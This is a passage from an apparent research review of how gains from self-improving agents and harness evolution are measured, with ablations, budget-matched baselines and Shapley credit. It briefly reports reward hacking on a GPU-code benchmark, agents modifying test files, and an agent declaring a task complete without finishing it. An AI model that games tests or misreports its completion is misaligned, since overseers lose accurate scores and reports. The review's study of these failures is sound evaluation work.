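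Differences of this size can easily arise by chance. Suppose a model solves 30 of the 120 tasks about half the time and always gets the same result on the other 90. If researchers tested two equally good pairs of agents, the difference between the pairs' totals would have a standard deviation of about 5.5 attempts, or 2.3 points. Two of the four gaps are smaller than that, and the other two are only about 1.3 times as large. The calculation also leaves out how much the agents would differ if the whole search ran again, which is the larger question. Yang and colleagues ran one search per condition and call for further work on how consistent the gains are across independent searches.

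With the improver fixed, the two lineages differed by 2.5 points for both model families, about as much as the conditions differ from each other. One GPT lineage did slightly better with the fixed improver than with the full system. All four averages favor the full system, but they are not four independent pieces of evidence, because both ablations for a model are compared with the same full run. If that run scored high by chance, both gaps are too large.

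The records carry lessons from an agent's own past and also show it what the other lineage built, and the agents often copied each other's tools. Removing the records takes away both, so the ablation cannot distinguish the effect of learning from experience from that of learning from the other lineage. An ablation that let each lineage read only its own records would help separate the two.

The evolved agents' behavior may help explain why the fixed improver did so little harm. One GPT lineage built a tool for reading long records of earlier edits, and the other copied it. Neither final GPT agent used the tool on any of the 269 benchmark tasks the researchers examined. Such a tool might make an agent a better improver, but it can raise the benchmark score only through the later edits it enables, and ten generations leave little time for that.

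A fixed improver can also keep finding gains for a long time. Weco's AIDE² uses an outer loop to rewrite a research agent that writes and tunes machine-learning code. According to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a summary of Weco's July report, the outer loop took 100 steps in eight days and produced seven successively better agents, rejecting about 90% of its proposals. The improver stayed the same during this run. Two of the resulting agents beat the version Weco's engineers had spent two years tuning.

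The outer loop used hidden scores to decide which agents to keep, while the research agents saw only a public score. This made it harder to succeed by fitting the visible tests. Because the hidden scores guided selection, they are validation scores, and benchmarks that played no part in the search provide better evidence. On one of these, a set of machine-learning competitions, the two best agents raised scores by 0.053 and 0.042, with p-values below 0.005. On another, which involves writing fast code for graphics processors, the rate of reward hacking, meaning high scores obtained by exploiting the test, fell from 63% in the starting agent to 34% in one of the evolved agents, compared with 42% in the hand-tuned agent.

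### Dropping the archive

The second main ablation of the Darwin Gödel Machine had a much larger effect than the first. It removed the archive, so the system always edited the newest version that still worked. The final agent scored 23.0% on SWE-bench and 14.0% on Polyglot, and its Polyglot score was the same as at the start.

Zhang and colleagues take this as support for open-ended exploration, the idea that mediocre agents can be stepping stones to much better ones. In the best SWE-bench agent's lineage, for example, scores twice fell from parent to child. But removing the archive prevents the system both from exploring several branches and from going back after a harmful edit. An ordinary search that keeps its best version so far would avoid the second problem without any exploration.

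The version that always edits the best agent in the archive scored 39.7% on SWE-bench, so being able to return to the best agent recovers about 17 of the 27 points lost without an archive. Exploring weaker agents as well accounts for the other 10. On Polyglot, the split is 16 and 8 points. These are single runs, but they suggest that most of the archive's value comes from protecting against bad edits.

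The hyperagent experiments had a similar outcome. Without an archive, the median scores were 0.0 on paper review and 0.116 on robotics. The 95% interval on paper review ran from 0 to 0.560, so at least some runs evidently went well. A lineage that cannot return to earlier agents seems to depend heavily on luck.

A single lineage can do well if each step is safer. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) had an agent try several edits separately, inspect the resulting programs, and combine the compatible parts into one successor. The only automatic checks tested whether the code still worked. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, this method raised the success rate from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine, rerun as a baseline, reached 86.7%, a difference of less than one task. Performance collapsed when the researchers removed the automatic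 checks.

### Swapping the improvers

A fixed-improver ablation compares two whole runs. After a few iterations, the two improvers are editing different agents, so a difference in final performance reflects both the improvers' skill and the agents they had to edit. A swap test avoids this by giving both improvers the same agent.

Zhang and colleagues ran such a test with their hyperagents. They took one evolved hyperagent from each of the five earlier runs and moved it to a new job, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They then combined the original and evolved improvers with the original and evolved task agents. They kept each improver frozen for 50 iterations, selected the best agent it produced by validation score, and measured that agent's gain in test accuracy over the starting agent.

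| Improver | Starting task agent | Median gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.000 | 0.000 to 0.130 |
| Original | Evolved | 0.100 | 0.000 to 0.560 |
| Evolved | Original | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Evolved | Evolved | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

The most important result is in the third row, where the evolved improver achieved a gain of 0.620 and the original achieved none, from the same starting agent and with the same number of iterations. This is much better evidence than a rising score along a lineage. Because the job was new, the gain is also unlikely to come merely from memorized facts about the old jobs. During the earlier runs, the improvers had built tools for tracking scores across versions and a memory for storing conclusions and plans.

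The result has the same weakness as the paper-review ablation, though. The original task agent scores zero at mathematics grading because its answers are in the wrong format, so an improver that reliably fixes the format can raise the score a lot without making the agent a better grader. The evolved improvers came from runs in which they had to solve this same problem for paper review. The experiment shows that they are better at getting a new agent to work, but it is weaker evidence that they are better at improving an agent that already works.

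Two further results suggest that the advantage is mainly a head start. In longer runs of 200 iterations, where the improver could keep changing, the evolved hyperagents reached 0.640 and the original reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. In another test, an evolved improver that started from a competent, human-designed grader raised accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. This gain was much smaller, and the researchers did not run the original improver from the same grader for comparison. Zhang and colleagues state that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

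Weco's swap test had a similar outcome, which its developers called inconclusive. When one of the evolved agents took over the outer loop of AIDE², it converged in about 20 steps instead of 40, Noqta reports, but its final result was not significantly better. Weco therefore places AIDE² only at Level 1, "Net Positive," on its own scale of recursive self-improvement, meaning that it improves an agent faster than human developers do under a fixed budget. Level 2, "Ignition," would require the improved agent to be a better improver, and Weco says that AIDE² has not reached it. iCompaas's summary of the scale lists the Darwin Gödel Machine and the hyperagents at Level 0, where a system improves itself autonomously but more slowly than people would.

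A more decisive swap test would build on these designs:

- **Improvers.** Researchers save the first and last improvers of a run and freeze both. They decide which versions to compare before seeing any results, since picking the best of many improvers brings back the luck of selection.
- **Starting agents.** Both improvers receive identical copies of several agents that neither has edited before. At least some of these should already work reasonably well, so that fixing a broken output format cannot decide the outcome.
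- **Budget.** Both get the same amount of money or computation, including the cost of testing candidates. Equal numbers of iterations are not enough if one improver spends more on each.
- **Everything else.** The language model, the diagnosis step, the method for choosing parents and the acceptance rule are the same for both.
- **Scoring.** The final agents attempt audit tasks that neither improver has seen, and the researchers repeat the whole procedure several times from each starting agent.

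The number of runs needed depends on the size of the advantage. If results vary between runs by 2.3 points, as they did for the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot, two or three runs per improver should be enough to detect a ten-point advantage. An 80% chance of detecting a three-point advantage, about the size of the largest gap in SelfSearch, would take about ten runs per improver. Twenty runs at the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench price would cost $440,000. A SelfSearch run with the DeepSeek models costs about $4 for the search and another $4 to test both final agents on the 120 tasks, so twenty would cost less than $200.

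## Harness evolution against baselines with the same budget

The ablations of the Darwin Gödel Machine compared self-modifying systems with each other. They did not compare these systems with the original agent using the same computation for more attempts at each task. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for harness evolution, the automatic revision of a harness over several rounds of testing, in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*.

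They find two faults in the usual evaluations. A self-modifying agent gets many attempts at each task and feedback on the results, but the baseline does not get the same. Developers also often report the final score on the tasks whose tests guided the edits.

### How extra attempts raise a score

Suppose an agent tries to fix 100 software bugs. It always fixes 43, never fixes 27, and fixes each of the other 30 half the time. With one attempt per bug, it fixes 58 on average. Suppose it then makes five attempts at each bug, and its developer uses the tests to pick out any attempt that passes. The agent misses one of those 30 bugs only if all five attempts fail, which happens one time in 32. It therefore fixes about 29 of the 30, and its score rises to about 72. The agent has not changed, and with one attempt at each of 100 similar bugs it would again fix about 58.

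Worthless edits can produce the same 14-point rise. If five versions of the agent each attempt every bug once, and the developer counts a bug as fixed when any version fixes it, the expected score is again 72.

Scoring only the final version, with one attempt per task, removes this effect but not the luck of selection. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) describes 16 runs of two evolution methods on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. The gains measured during the runs, with one attempt per task, grew to between 6.9 and 9.0 points. When the researchers rescored every version on the same tasks with eight fresh attempts each, the changes ranged from −3.2 to +0.4 points.

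Extra attempts and good edits also help with different kinds of failure. Extra attempts help with the 30 bugs the agent sometimes fixes. If one bad habit causes all its failures on the other 27, more attempts won't help, but a single new instruction might let it fix them all.

### Five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench

Wang and colleagues used Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 tasks. They started every method from the same minimal harness, with one tool for running shell commands, and allowed five attempts per task.

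- **Parallel sampling** makes five independent attempts.
- **Sequential refinement** makes five attempts in a row, each informed by a summary of the one before.
- **Harness evolution** tries five successive harnesses on the whole set of tasks, with one attempt per task each time. The team used an existing method, Agentic Harness Engineering, but switched off the part that imports harnesses already tuned to the benchmark.
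- **Harness scaling**, which the team introduced, revises the harness separately for each task between attempts.

Parallel sampling and sequential refinement are forms of test-time scaling, which uses more computation on a task without changing the agent. The budget did not count the writing of edits, so the comparison favors the two methods that write them.

In one setting, the agents had no access to the benchmark's tests. With parallel attempts, the model chose the best one itself, and the other methods used their last attempt or last harness. In the other setting, test results guided the revisions and identified successful attempts. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, with two runs each.

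| Method | Without tests | With tests, single result | With tests, any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Parallel sampling with tests raised the score by 14.4 points without changing the harness, much as in the bug-fixing example. Its score is the same for a single result as when any attempt counts, because the tests identify a successful attempt whenever there is one. Harness evolution gained only 2.1 points on a single result but 11.4 when any of five attempts counted, so Wang and colleagues attribute most of its gain to repeated attempts.

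Comparing parallel sampling's 82.0 with harness evolution's 69.7 would be unfair to harness evolution, because parallel sampling uses each task's own tests to choose its answer. If both methods get credit for a task when any of five attempts succeeds, parallel sampling leads by three points. That lead comes entirely from GPT-5.4 mini (74.1 against 64.6). With GPT-5.4, harness evolution was slightly ahead, at 89.3 to 87.1. Small gaps mean little here, since the original harness scored 59.4 with GPT-5.4 mini in one setting and 56.9 in the other, although the agent had not changed.

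Doubling the budget to ten attempts with Claude Opus 4.6 did not show a clear advantage either. With tests, parallel sampling solved 88.7% of the tasks in at least one attempt and harness evolution solved 86.5%. Harness scaling reached 94.4% and sequential refinement 93.1%, a difference the team says is within the variation between runs.

*The Little Scientist* (2026) reports a related result from a genomics benchmark. The best of many outputs that a model produced without an improvement loop scored 0.876 on held-out data, and the best output from a loop scored 0.874. The loops produced good results more reliably, but their best result was no better than what the model could already produce by luck.

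### Scores on tasks the agent had not seen

To test directly for lasting improvement, Wang and colleagues split the benchmark into 45 training, 10 validation and 34 audit tasks. They evolved harnesses on the training tasks, chose one by its validation score, and gave it one attempt at each audit task. The average score over the three models was 63.2% with both the original and the evolved harness. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed level, and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4.

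The team also read the edits and concluded that most "memorize fixes" instead of capturing strategies. For example, on a task that involved counting a dataset's tokens, harness scaling wrote facts about that dataset into the prompt. Such an edit can raise the score on the same task even with a single attempt, but it is useless on other tasks. Harness evolution also wrote more general rules, such as reminders to produce output before time runs out, but the hardest tasks remained unsolved.

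This experiment is good evidence against a large general gain, but it could easily miss a small one. Suppose a model solves 11 of the 34 audit tasks half the time and always gets the same result on the rest. With two runs per harness, the difference between two equally good harnesses would have a standard deviation of about five points for one model and three for the average of three models. A true gain of four points could therefore go unnoticed. The choice of harness was also crude, because with only 10 validation tasks, each task changes the score by 10 points.

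### Games where evolution helped

Wang and colleagues suggest that Terminal-Bench leaves harness evolution little room to improve results. Agents already score high on it, and a shell and a short prompt are enough for most of the tasks they can solve, so the remaining failures may come from the model. Developers may also have trained the models for this kind of task, or the models may not yet be good enough to redesign a whole harness. The team therefore turned to hard, unfamiliar games that give detailed feedback throughout play.

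ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games whose rules and goals the agent must discover by playing. The score for each level is

min(1.15, (human actions / agent actions)²)

An agent that needs twice as many actions as a person scores 0.25 on that level, and later levels count for more. Each agent had up to 2,000 actions per game. The baseline was sequential refinement with a fixed harness, which was the game-playing harness VISTA with its memory switched off. In the other versions, the agent could edit parts of its harness as it played.

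| Version | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed harness | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Editable memory | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Editable memory, skills, tools and hooks | 77.5 | 38.2 |

The fully editable harness improved on the baseline by 79% with one model and 81% with the other. It scored higher on 19 of the 25 games with Claude and 18 with GPT, so a few lucky games cannot explain the result.

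In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra misread some small symbols and, with only an editable memory, cleared one of six levels in 1,415 actions. When it could write tools, it wrote a program that compared the symbols pixel by pixel, and it finished all six levels in 256 actions.

The two sides had equal budgets of game actions but not of computation. Reasoning and running tools did not count as game actions. Claude performed an average of 169 harness operations per game with the fully editable harness, compared with 24 when it could edit only its memory.

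The test on EdgeBench, a benchmark of long tasks with rich feedback, had a stricter budget of 12 hours, including the time spent editing the harness. On five of its games, agents wrote and refined programs that play or manage the game. Harness scaling raised the average score from 48.3 to 54.7 (13.3%) with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 (8.5%) with GPT-5.4. This evidence is weaker because harness scaling came out ahead in seven of ten comparisons, and a result at least that good would happen by chance about one time in six. Most of GPT-5.4's gain also came from one theme-park game.

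Neither set of game experiments included parallel sampling, the best method on Terminal-Bench when tests were unavailable. The edits were also specific to each game, and the team did not test whether tools from one game help in another. The results support editing the harness to work through a long task, but they do not show that the agent becomes better at new tasks. They also do not establish which feature of the games mattered, because the models, the starting harnesses and the kind of feedback changed along with the tasks.

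### Writing edits and benefiting from them

Harness evolution can fail because the improver writes poor edits or because the agent makes poor use of good ones. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, separated these abilities with a crossed design. They paired seven improvers with the same three agents, then six agents with the same three improvers. For agent f and improver e, the gain is

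Δ(f, e) = score of f with e's edits − score of f with the original harness

An improver's rating is its average gain over the three agents. An agent's rating is its largest gain with any of the three improvers.

The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, MCP-Atlas and *SkillsBench* (2026). MCP-Atlas tests external tool use, and SkillsBench tests the use of written procedures called skills. The agents attempted the tasks in a stream, and the researchers recorded the score on each task before the improver could learn from it, so an edit could not raise the score on the task that prompted it.

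The improvers differed little in absolute terms. Their average gains ranged from 5.9 to 8.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, 0.6 to 3.6 on MCP-Atlas and 0.7 to 3.8 on SkillsBench. Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model, had the highest average gain on SkillsBench, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. On one task, these two models wrote skills with the same five steps, and either skill raised the same agent's score from 0.67 to 1.0. Lin and colleagues conclude that the ability to write useful edits is "flat," meaning it hardly depends on how well a model solves tasks.

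That conclusion fits the SWE-bench results best. On MCP-Atlas, the best improver, Claude Opus 4.6, produced six times the gain of the worst. The scoring method also makes improvers look more alike, because the early tasks in the stream use a harness that the improver has hardly changed. Task order may matter too. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) reports that shuffling the tasks turned an expected gain of 1.5% into a loss of 4.5% for agents that learn through memory.

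Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found much larger differences with *Evo-Bench*, a benchmark built to measure improvers. They had nine models improve the harness of one fixed agent, then scored the results on 448 separate tasks. The original harness scored 29.7, and the gains ranged from 6.2 points with Gemma-4-31B to 16.6 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the gain came from search tasks, for which the original harness had no dedicated web tools, so a good improver had something substantial to build. They also chose tasks on which better harnesses tend to score higher. The results, from one run per improver, fit Wang and colleagues' view that evolution helps where the harness matters, and suggest that improver strength matters there too.

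In Lin and colleagues' study, agents differed more than improvers did. Each cell in the table gives an agent's largest gain, with its starting score in brackets.

| Agent | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | +4.4 (from 3.6) | +1.0 (from 3.6) | +5.8 (from 0.0) |
| Qwen3-235B | +19.3 (from 20.7) | +4.3 (from 25.0) | +1.1 (from 4.7) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +15.8 (from 26.2) | +7.0 (from 28.0) | +7.0 (from 0.0) |
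| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +2.4 (from 66.0) | +3.6 (from 42.4) | +15.1 (from 5.8) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.8 (from 73.2) | +3.2 (from 54.0) | +3.5 (from 24.4) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +2.6 (from 74.2) | +3.6 (from 61.0) | +5.8 (from 25.6) |

On SWE-bench Verified and MCP-Atlas, agents of moderate ability gained the most. The strongest agents had less room to improve, but this cannot explain the small gains of Qwen3-32B, which had the most room. The pattern on SkillsBench is less clear. Rating each agent by the largest of its three gains also makes every agent look better. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 is rated +2.4 on SWE-bench Verified, even though two of the three improvers lowered its score there.

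The records from SkillsBench suggest why weak agents gain little. Qwen3-32B loaded a skill in only 25% of its runs, compared with 96% for Claude Opus 4.6. When they loaded one, a judging model found that Qwen3-32B followed it 14% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 76% of the time. Qwen3-235B loaded skills as often as Claude Opus 4.6 but followed them only 35% of the time. In one run, Qwen3-32B loaded a skill that listed several ways to turn text into speech, failed with the first, and declared the task complete without trying the others. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) found a related weakness by altering what agents had stored. The agents relied on raw records of past runs but often overlooked or misread condensed lessons.

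Lin and colleagues advise developers to spend more on the agent than on the improver, but SkillsBench gives a reason for caution. It reports that three strong agents gained between 18.2 and 24.8 points from human-curated skills, but scored 8.1 to 11.5 points below their no-skill baseline when they wrote their own skills before starting. These agents could clearly benefit from good skills, so the problem was the skills they wrote. Unlike the improvers in the crossed design, they had no earlier results to learn from, which may account for much of the difference.

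### Gains borrowed from a stronger improver

If a strong model edits a weaker agent's harness, the agent may improve only because the edits contain the stronger model's knowledge. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* with an improver-strength ablation. It replaces the improver with a different model, unlike the fixed-improver ablation.

The method sorts each failure into a type, such as code that was never built, and suggests which part of the harness to change. The improver then proposes an edit and predicts which tasks the edit will fix. In the ablation, DeepSeek-V4-Flash repaired Go programs, and three models served in turn as the improver. The scores come from audit tasks.

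| Improver | Score |
|---|---|
| None (original harness) | 18.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (the agent's own model) | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.6% |

The agent gained 14.8 points with its own model as the improver and 17.1 with the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, so most of the gain did not depend on a stronger model. The ablation cannot rule out a modest advantage for the stronger improver, because it used a single evolution run per improver and the 14.8-point gain has a standard error of 7.5 points. It also covers only one language and one agent.

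The edits that mattered were also easy to write. Across eight programming languages and three models, the evolved agents did better than the original ones on 256 test tasks. On 81% of these, the original agent had edited a test file. The benchmark applies its own changes to the test files when it grades a repair, so the agent's edit could cause a conflict and give a correct repair a score of zero. Once the method had identified this failure, even a small model could write the rule "never modify test files." Yang and colleagues accept that part of the gain reflects how the benchmark grades repairs, and the same rule might matter much less elsewhere.

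The researchers did not compare harness evolution with an agent that uses the same amount of computation for extra attempts, and they call this the most informative missing comparison. Extra attempts might not have helped much in one of the largest improvements, where Claude Haiku 4.5's score on C++ tasks rose from 12.9% to 87.1%. Sixteen of the 18 failures that prompted the first edit happened because the agent changed test files, which it would probably have done again on every new attempt.

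## Agentic Harness Engineering and the search for the edits that matter

Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE) brought no gain on unseen tasks. In April 2026, Lin, Liu and colleagues had reported in *Agentic Harness Engineering* that the method raised an agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0% over ten iterations. To investigate which edits were responsible, they required the improver to predict the effects of every edit and later tested parts of the finished harness separately.

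### A prediction for every edit

AHE starts from a harness whose only tool runs shell commands. It stores the harness as separate files, so the improver can change or restore one part without touching the rest. The parts include the system prompt, tools, long-term memory and middleware, which is code that runs between the agent's steps and can inspect or block them. Each iteration has five steps.

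1. The agent attempts all 89 tasks, at least twice each.
2. The system compares the results with the predictions from the previous iteration and reverts edits that failed.
3. A debugging agent reads the records of the runs and reports on why each task succeeded or failed.
4. The improver edits the harness. For each edit it names the evidence, the suspected cause, the tasks it expects to fix and the tasks it might break.
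5. The system saves each edit as a separate version, so that it can undo that edit alone.

The improver cannot change the tests, the model or the model's reasoning budget, but its instructions let it keep, refine or roll back an edit after reading the comparison. When the score fell from 75.8% to 73.0% at iteration 7, it repaired two earlier edits instead of removing them.

On average, 33.7% of the predicted fixes occurred, and the predictions covered 51.4% of the fixes that occurred. Lin and colleagues compare the first figure with 6.5% for random predictions drawn from all 89 tasks, including those the agent already solves. If a quarter of the tasks are failing at any time, random picks among only the failing tasks would be right about 26% of the time, so the improver's advantage over chance would be modest.

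The agent was worse at predicting regressions than fixes. Over nine rounds it predicted 43 regressions, of which five occurred, and it missed another 40. Random guesses would have caught two or three. The reported baselines imply about 52 fixes over the same rounds, so fixes outnumbered regressions by only about seven.

The check can also credit the wrong edit. In one task, the agent rendered a correct image and then deleted it while cleaning up. In response, the improver made two edits in the same round, adding a prompt rule against disturbing finished work and a guard in the shell tool that blocks such deletions. It predicted that each edit would fix the same four tasks. The image task went from no successes in two attempts to two, which confirmed both predictions, although either edit alone might have been enough.

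### Results on the same tasks and on others

The harness's best score, 77.0% in iteration 8, came from the same tasks that had guided the edits. Suppose the agent solves 28 of the 89 tasks about half the time and always gets the same result on the rest. With two attempts per task, a version's score would then have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, and picking the best of ten equally good versions would add about three points on average. Such luck probably explains some but not all of the 7.3-point gain.

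Some of the knowledge may also have come from outside the run. During the first iteration, a separate agent searches the web for techniques used by leading Terminal-Bench agents and writes them up as skills, which the improver may keep or discard.

The team tested the finished harness, unchanged, on SWE-bench Verified. It solved 75.6% of the 500 tasks, two more than the original harness (75.2%). Its 12% reduction in token use is the more convincing benefit.

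Lin and colleagues also tried the harness with other models. The score rose by 10.1 points with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 6.3 with Qwen-3.6-Plus and 5.1 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They infer that the harness contains general engineering experience. However, these models attempted the same 89 tasks, so lessons specific to those tasks would have helped them too. The tests are good evidence that the harness does not depend on one model, but weak evidence that it helps with new tasks.

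### Which parts carried the gain

In the component ablation, the team put one evolved part at a time into the original harness.

| Harness | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.7% | – |
| Evolved memory only | 75.3% | +5.6 |
| Evolved tools only | 73.0% | +3.3 |
| Evolved middleware only | 71.9% | +2.2 |
| Evolved system prompt only | 67.4% | −2.3 |
| Full evolved harness | 77.0% | +7.3 |

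The memory holds 12 lessons about cases that are easy to get wrong. The evolved shell tool shows the agent relevant hints from nearby files, and the middleware forces a final check before the agent finishes. Each of these three components raised the score on its own. The system prompt, with 79 lines of general rules, lowered it by the equivalent of two tasks.

Lin and colleagues point out that the three gains add up to 11.1 points, more than the full harness gained. They suggest that the memory, middleware and prompt all push the agent toward the same final checks and so waste turns when combined. This is plausible, but the numbers are weak evidence for it, because once the prompt's loss is included, the four changes add up to 8.8 points, only 1.5 more than the full gain.

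The individual figures are uncertain as well. Every score for a partial harness, even within each level of difficulty, corresponds to a whole number of tasks, which suggests that each version attempted each task only once. Under the same assumption about 28 uncertain tasks, the difference between such a score and the original harness's score has a standard deviation of about 3.6 points, and only the memory's gain is larger than that.

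The run itself also complicates the result. In the first round, the improver wrote 68 lines of prompt rules and let the agent set its own time limits for commands, and the score rose to a new high. The rules may work only in combination with other parts, as the team believes, or the time limits may have caused the rise. The team did not remove single parts from the finished harness, so we also don't know whether a part such as the middleware still matters when the others are present.

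### Ablating the process that made the agent

AHE's component ablation tests the finished agent's components separately, which helps a developer decide what to keep. Researchers can also do a process ablation, in which they remove a step from the process that evolved the agent and run the evolution again. This helps them decide how to set up the next evolution run. The Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed-improver ablation was a process ablation. A component ablation can miss the value of a checking step, because the step may leave nothing in the finished agent to remove, even if the agent would have been much worse without it.

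Process ablations also take far longer. Testing one evolved component of AHE takes a single pass through 89 tasks, while repeating the evolution takes about 32 hours and its outcome varies from run to run.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *VERSE*, ran process ablations on a system that adds three aids to an existing method of harness evolution:

- **Attribution** looks for the steps that caused a failure. It reruns parts of a failed run and keeps the few steps that still produce the same failure. In a separate study, this cut the median failed run from 129 steps to 8.
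- **Verification** lets the improver try a draft edit on up to three training tasks before submitting it. A task counts as fixed only if the agent passes twice. Other tools replay a failure or change one of its steps.
- **The training audit** records which training tasks still show each type of failure after every round. Despite its name, it is part of the improvement process and not an independent check.

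The researchers added all three aids to their own version of AHE, which copies only how AHE presents evidence to the improver. They then removed the aids and evolved the agent again. The table shows the percentage of 108 unseen Python tasks the agent solved, for two sets of models.

| Process | Qwen models | Closed-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| All three aids | 38.0 | 32.7 |
| Without verification | 37.7 | 30.6 |
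| Without the training audit | 36.7 | 30.3 |
| Without attribution or the training audit | 35.8 | 30.9 |
| AHE alone | 34.0 | 29.3 |

With the closed-weight models, removing the training audit caused the largest drop, 2.5 points. With the Qwen models, removing it caused a drop of 1.2 points, and removing attribution as well brought the drop to 2.2 points.

Each row comes from one evolution run, and these differences are small. In another run with the closed-weight models, the selection procedure rejected every edit and returned the original agent, which scored 31.8%. The same agent had scored 28.7% in an earlier test. This 3.1-point gap is larger than the drop in score after any removal in the table.

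Removing verification had little effect with the Qwen models, probably because the improver hardly used it. The improver's first nine trial runs all showed that its drafts did not work, and it stopped running trials after the second round. An ablation measures what a component contributed as the system used it, which may be much less than it could contribute.

In *Position*, published in February 2026, Lin, Lu and colleagues give verification a more important role. Their method, A-Evolve, divides the improver's work into diagnosis, planning, updating and verification. On 50 test tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark of tool use, the full process raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 32% to 64%. The researchers also removed diagnosis, planning, verification, or the tools for analyzing evidence, one at a time. Removing verification lowered the score most, but every reduced version still beat the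 original agent.

"Verification" means different things in the two systems. In A-Evolve it is the acceptance rule, and without it A-Evolve kept defective edits, including tools with syntax errors. In VERSE it is optional advice to the improver. Even without it, VERSE compares drafts on training tasks, checks that the chosen one runs, and selects the final harness by its validation score. The results are therefore compatible, because removing the only barrier to bad edits should do more harm than removing one of several.

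The improver's predictions in VERSE also show why such barriers matter. Across 18 evolution runs, only one in ten of the fixes it predicted happened. Half of all changes in task results did not appear again in a second run. Counting only those that did, the submitted edits fixed 148 validation tasks and broke 134.

In the closed-weight column, removing the training audit lowered the score by 2.5 points, but removing both the audit and attribution lowered it by only 1.8. This difference could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that attribution without a record across rounds may lead the improver to focus on less important causes. Attribution would then be useful only alongside the audit and harmful without it, so no single number could describe its contribution.

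### Dividing the credit between two edits

The same difficulty arises with edits to an agent. A hypothetical agent solves 60 of 100 tasks and fails some of the others because it deletes finished files. One edit adds a rule to its prompt against deleting them, and another adds a guard that blocks the deletions. The agent solves 66 tasks with only the rule, 68 with only the guard, and 69 with both.

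An add-one-in ablation, like AHE's, adds each edit on its own to the original agent. A leave-one-out ablation removes one edit at a time from the finished agent. A factorial ablation tests every combination of edits and can average each edit's effect across them.

| Ablation | Credit for the rule | Credit for the guard | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add-one-in | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 3 | 4 |
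| Factorial, averaged | 3.5 | 5.5 | 9 |

Together, the two edits actually add nine points. Add-one-in counts their shared benefit twice, and leave-one-out omits it. A developer who trusted the leave-one-out result might remove both edits as nearly useless and lose all nine points.

Edits that work only in combination produce the opposite error. If one edit adds a search tool and another adds an instruction to use it, each might add nothing alone while the two together add eight points. Add-one-in gives them no credit, and leave-one-out gives eight points to each. The factorial average gives each four points.

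Lloyd Shapley introduced the general form of this average in 1953, as a way to divide the gains from cooperation in game theory. For k edits, the credit for edit i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (k − |S| − 1)! / k! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other edits, including the empty set. |S| is the number of edits in S, and v(S) is the agent's score with exactly those edits. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which the edits in S come before i and the rest come after it. With two edits, both weights are 1/2. With three, the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each single edit and 1/3 for the pair. The credits always add up to the total gain.

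Exact Shapley credit for k edits requires scores for all 2ᵏ combinations. Leave-one-out and add-one-in each need scores for only k + 2 versions, including the original and finished agents. For four edits, that means 16 versions for Shapley credit and 6 for either of the other methods. For ten edits the numbers are 1,024 and 12, and for 20 they are 1,048,576 and 22. Repeated runs multiply these numbers.

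The team had already tested six of the 16 combinations of AHE's four components. Testing the other ten, with one attempt per task, would have taken 890 attempts, about half as many as the evolution itself. It would also have made the estimates more precise, because each component's Shapley credit uses all 16 scores. If each score has a standard error of three points, a component's credit has a standard error of about 1.7 points, compared with 4.2 for a single difference between two scores.

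With more edits, researchers can estimate each edit's credit by adding the edits in a random sample of orders. Fifty orders of 20 edits require testing at most 952 versions, which is manageable only if each test uses few resources. Researchers can also group related edits, as AHE's developers did, but then they can't tell how much each edit in a group contributed.

Wang and colleagues ran a small factorial ablation on the improvement process. They varied whether the improver could modify its own prompts and tools and whether it could test a draft edit in a trial run. With neither ability, the evolved agent solved 39.2% of the test tasks. Self-modification alone gave 31.8%, trial runs alone 39.8%, and both together 41.0%. Self-modification lowered the score by 7.4 points without trial runs and raised it by 1.2 with them, so its Shapley credit, the average of the two effects, was −3.1 points.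 The practical lesson, which is not visible in the average, is to allow self-modification only with trial runs.

That lesson is based on one run per combination. The 31.8% comes from a run in which no evolved version beat the original agent on the validation tasks. An early edit in that run contained faulty code that caused errors in 13 of 50 validation runs. When the team repeated the experiment on Terminal-Bench with other models, self-modification made no difference without trial runs and added 0.4 points with them.

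### Edits that depend on earlier edits

All of these methods treat the edits as a fixed list, but during evolution the improver writes each edit in response to the failures of the agent that earlier edits produced.

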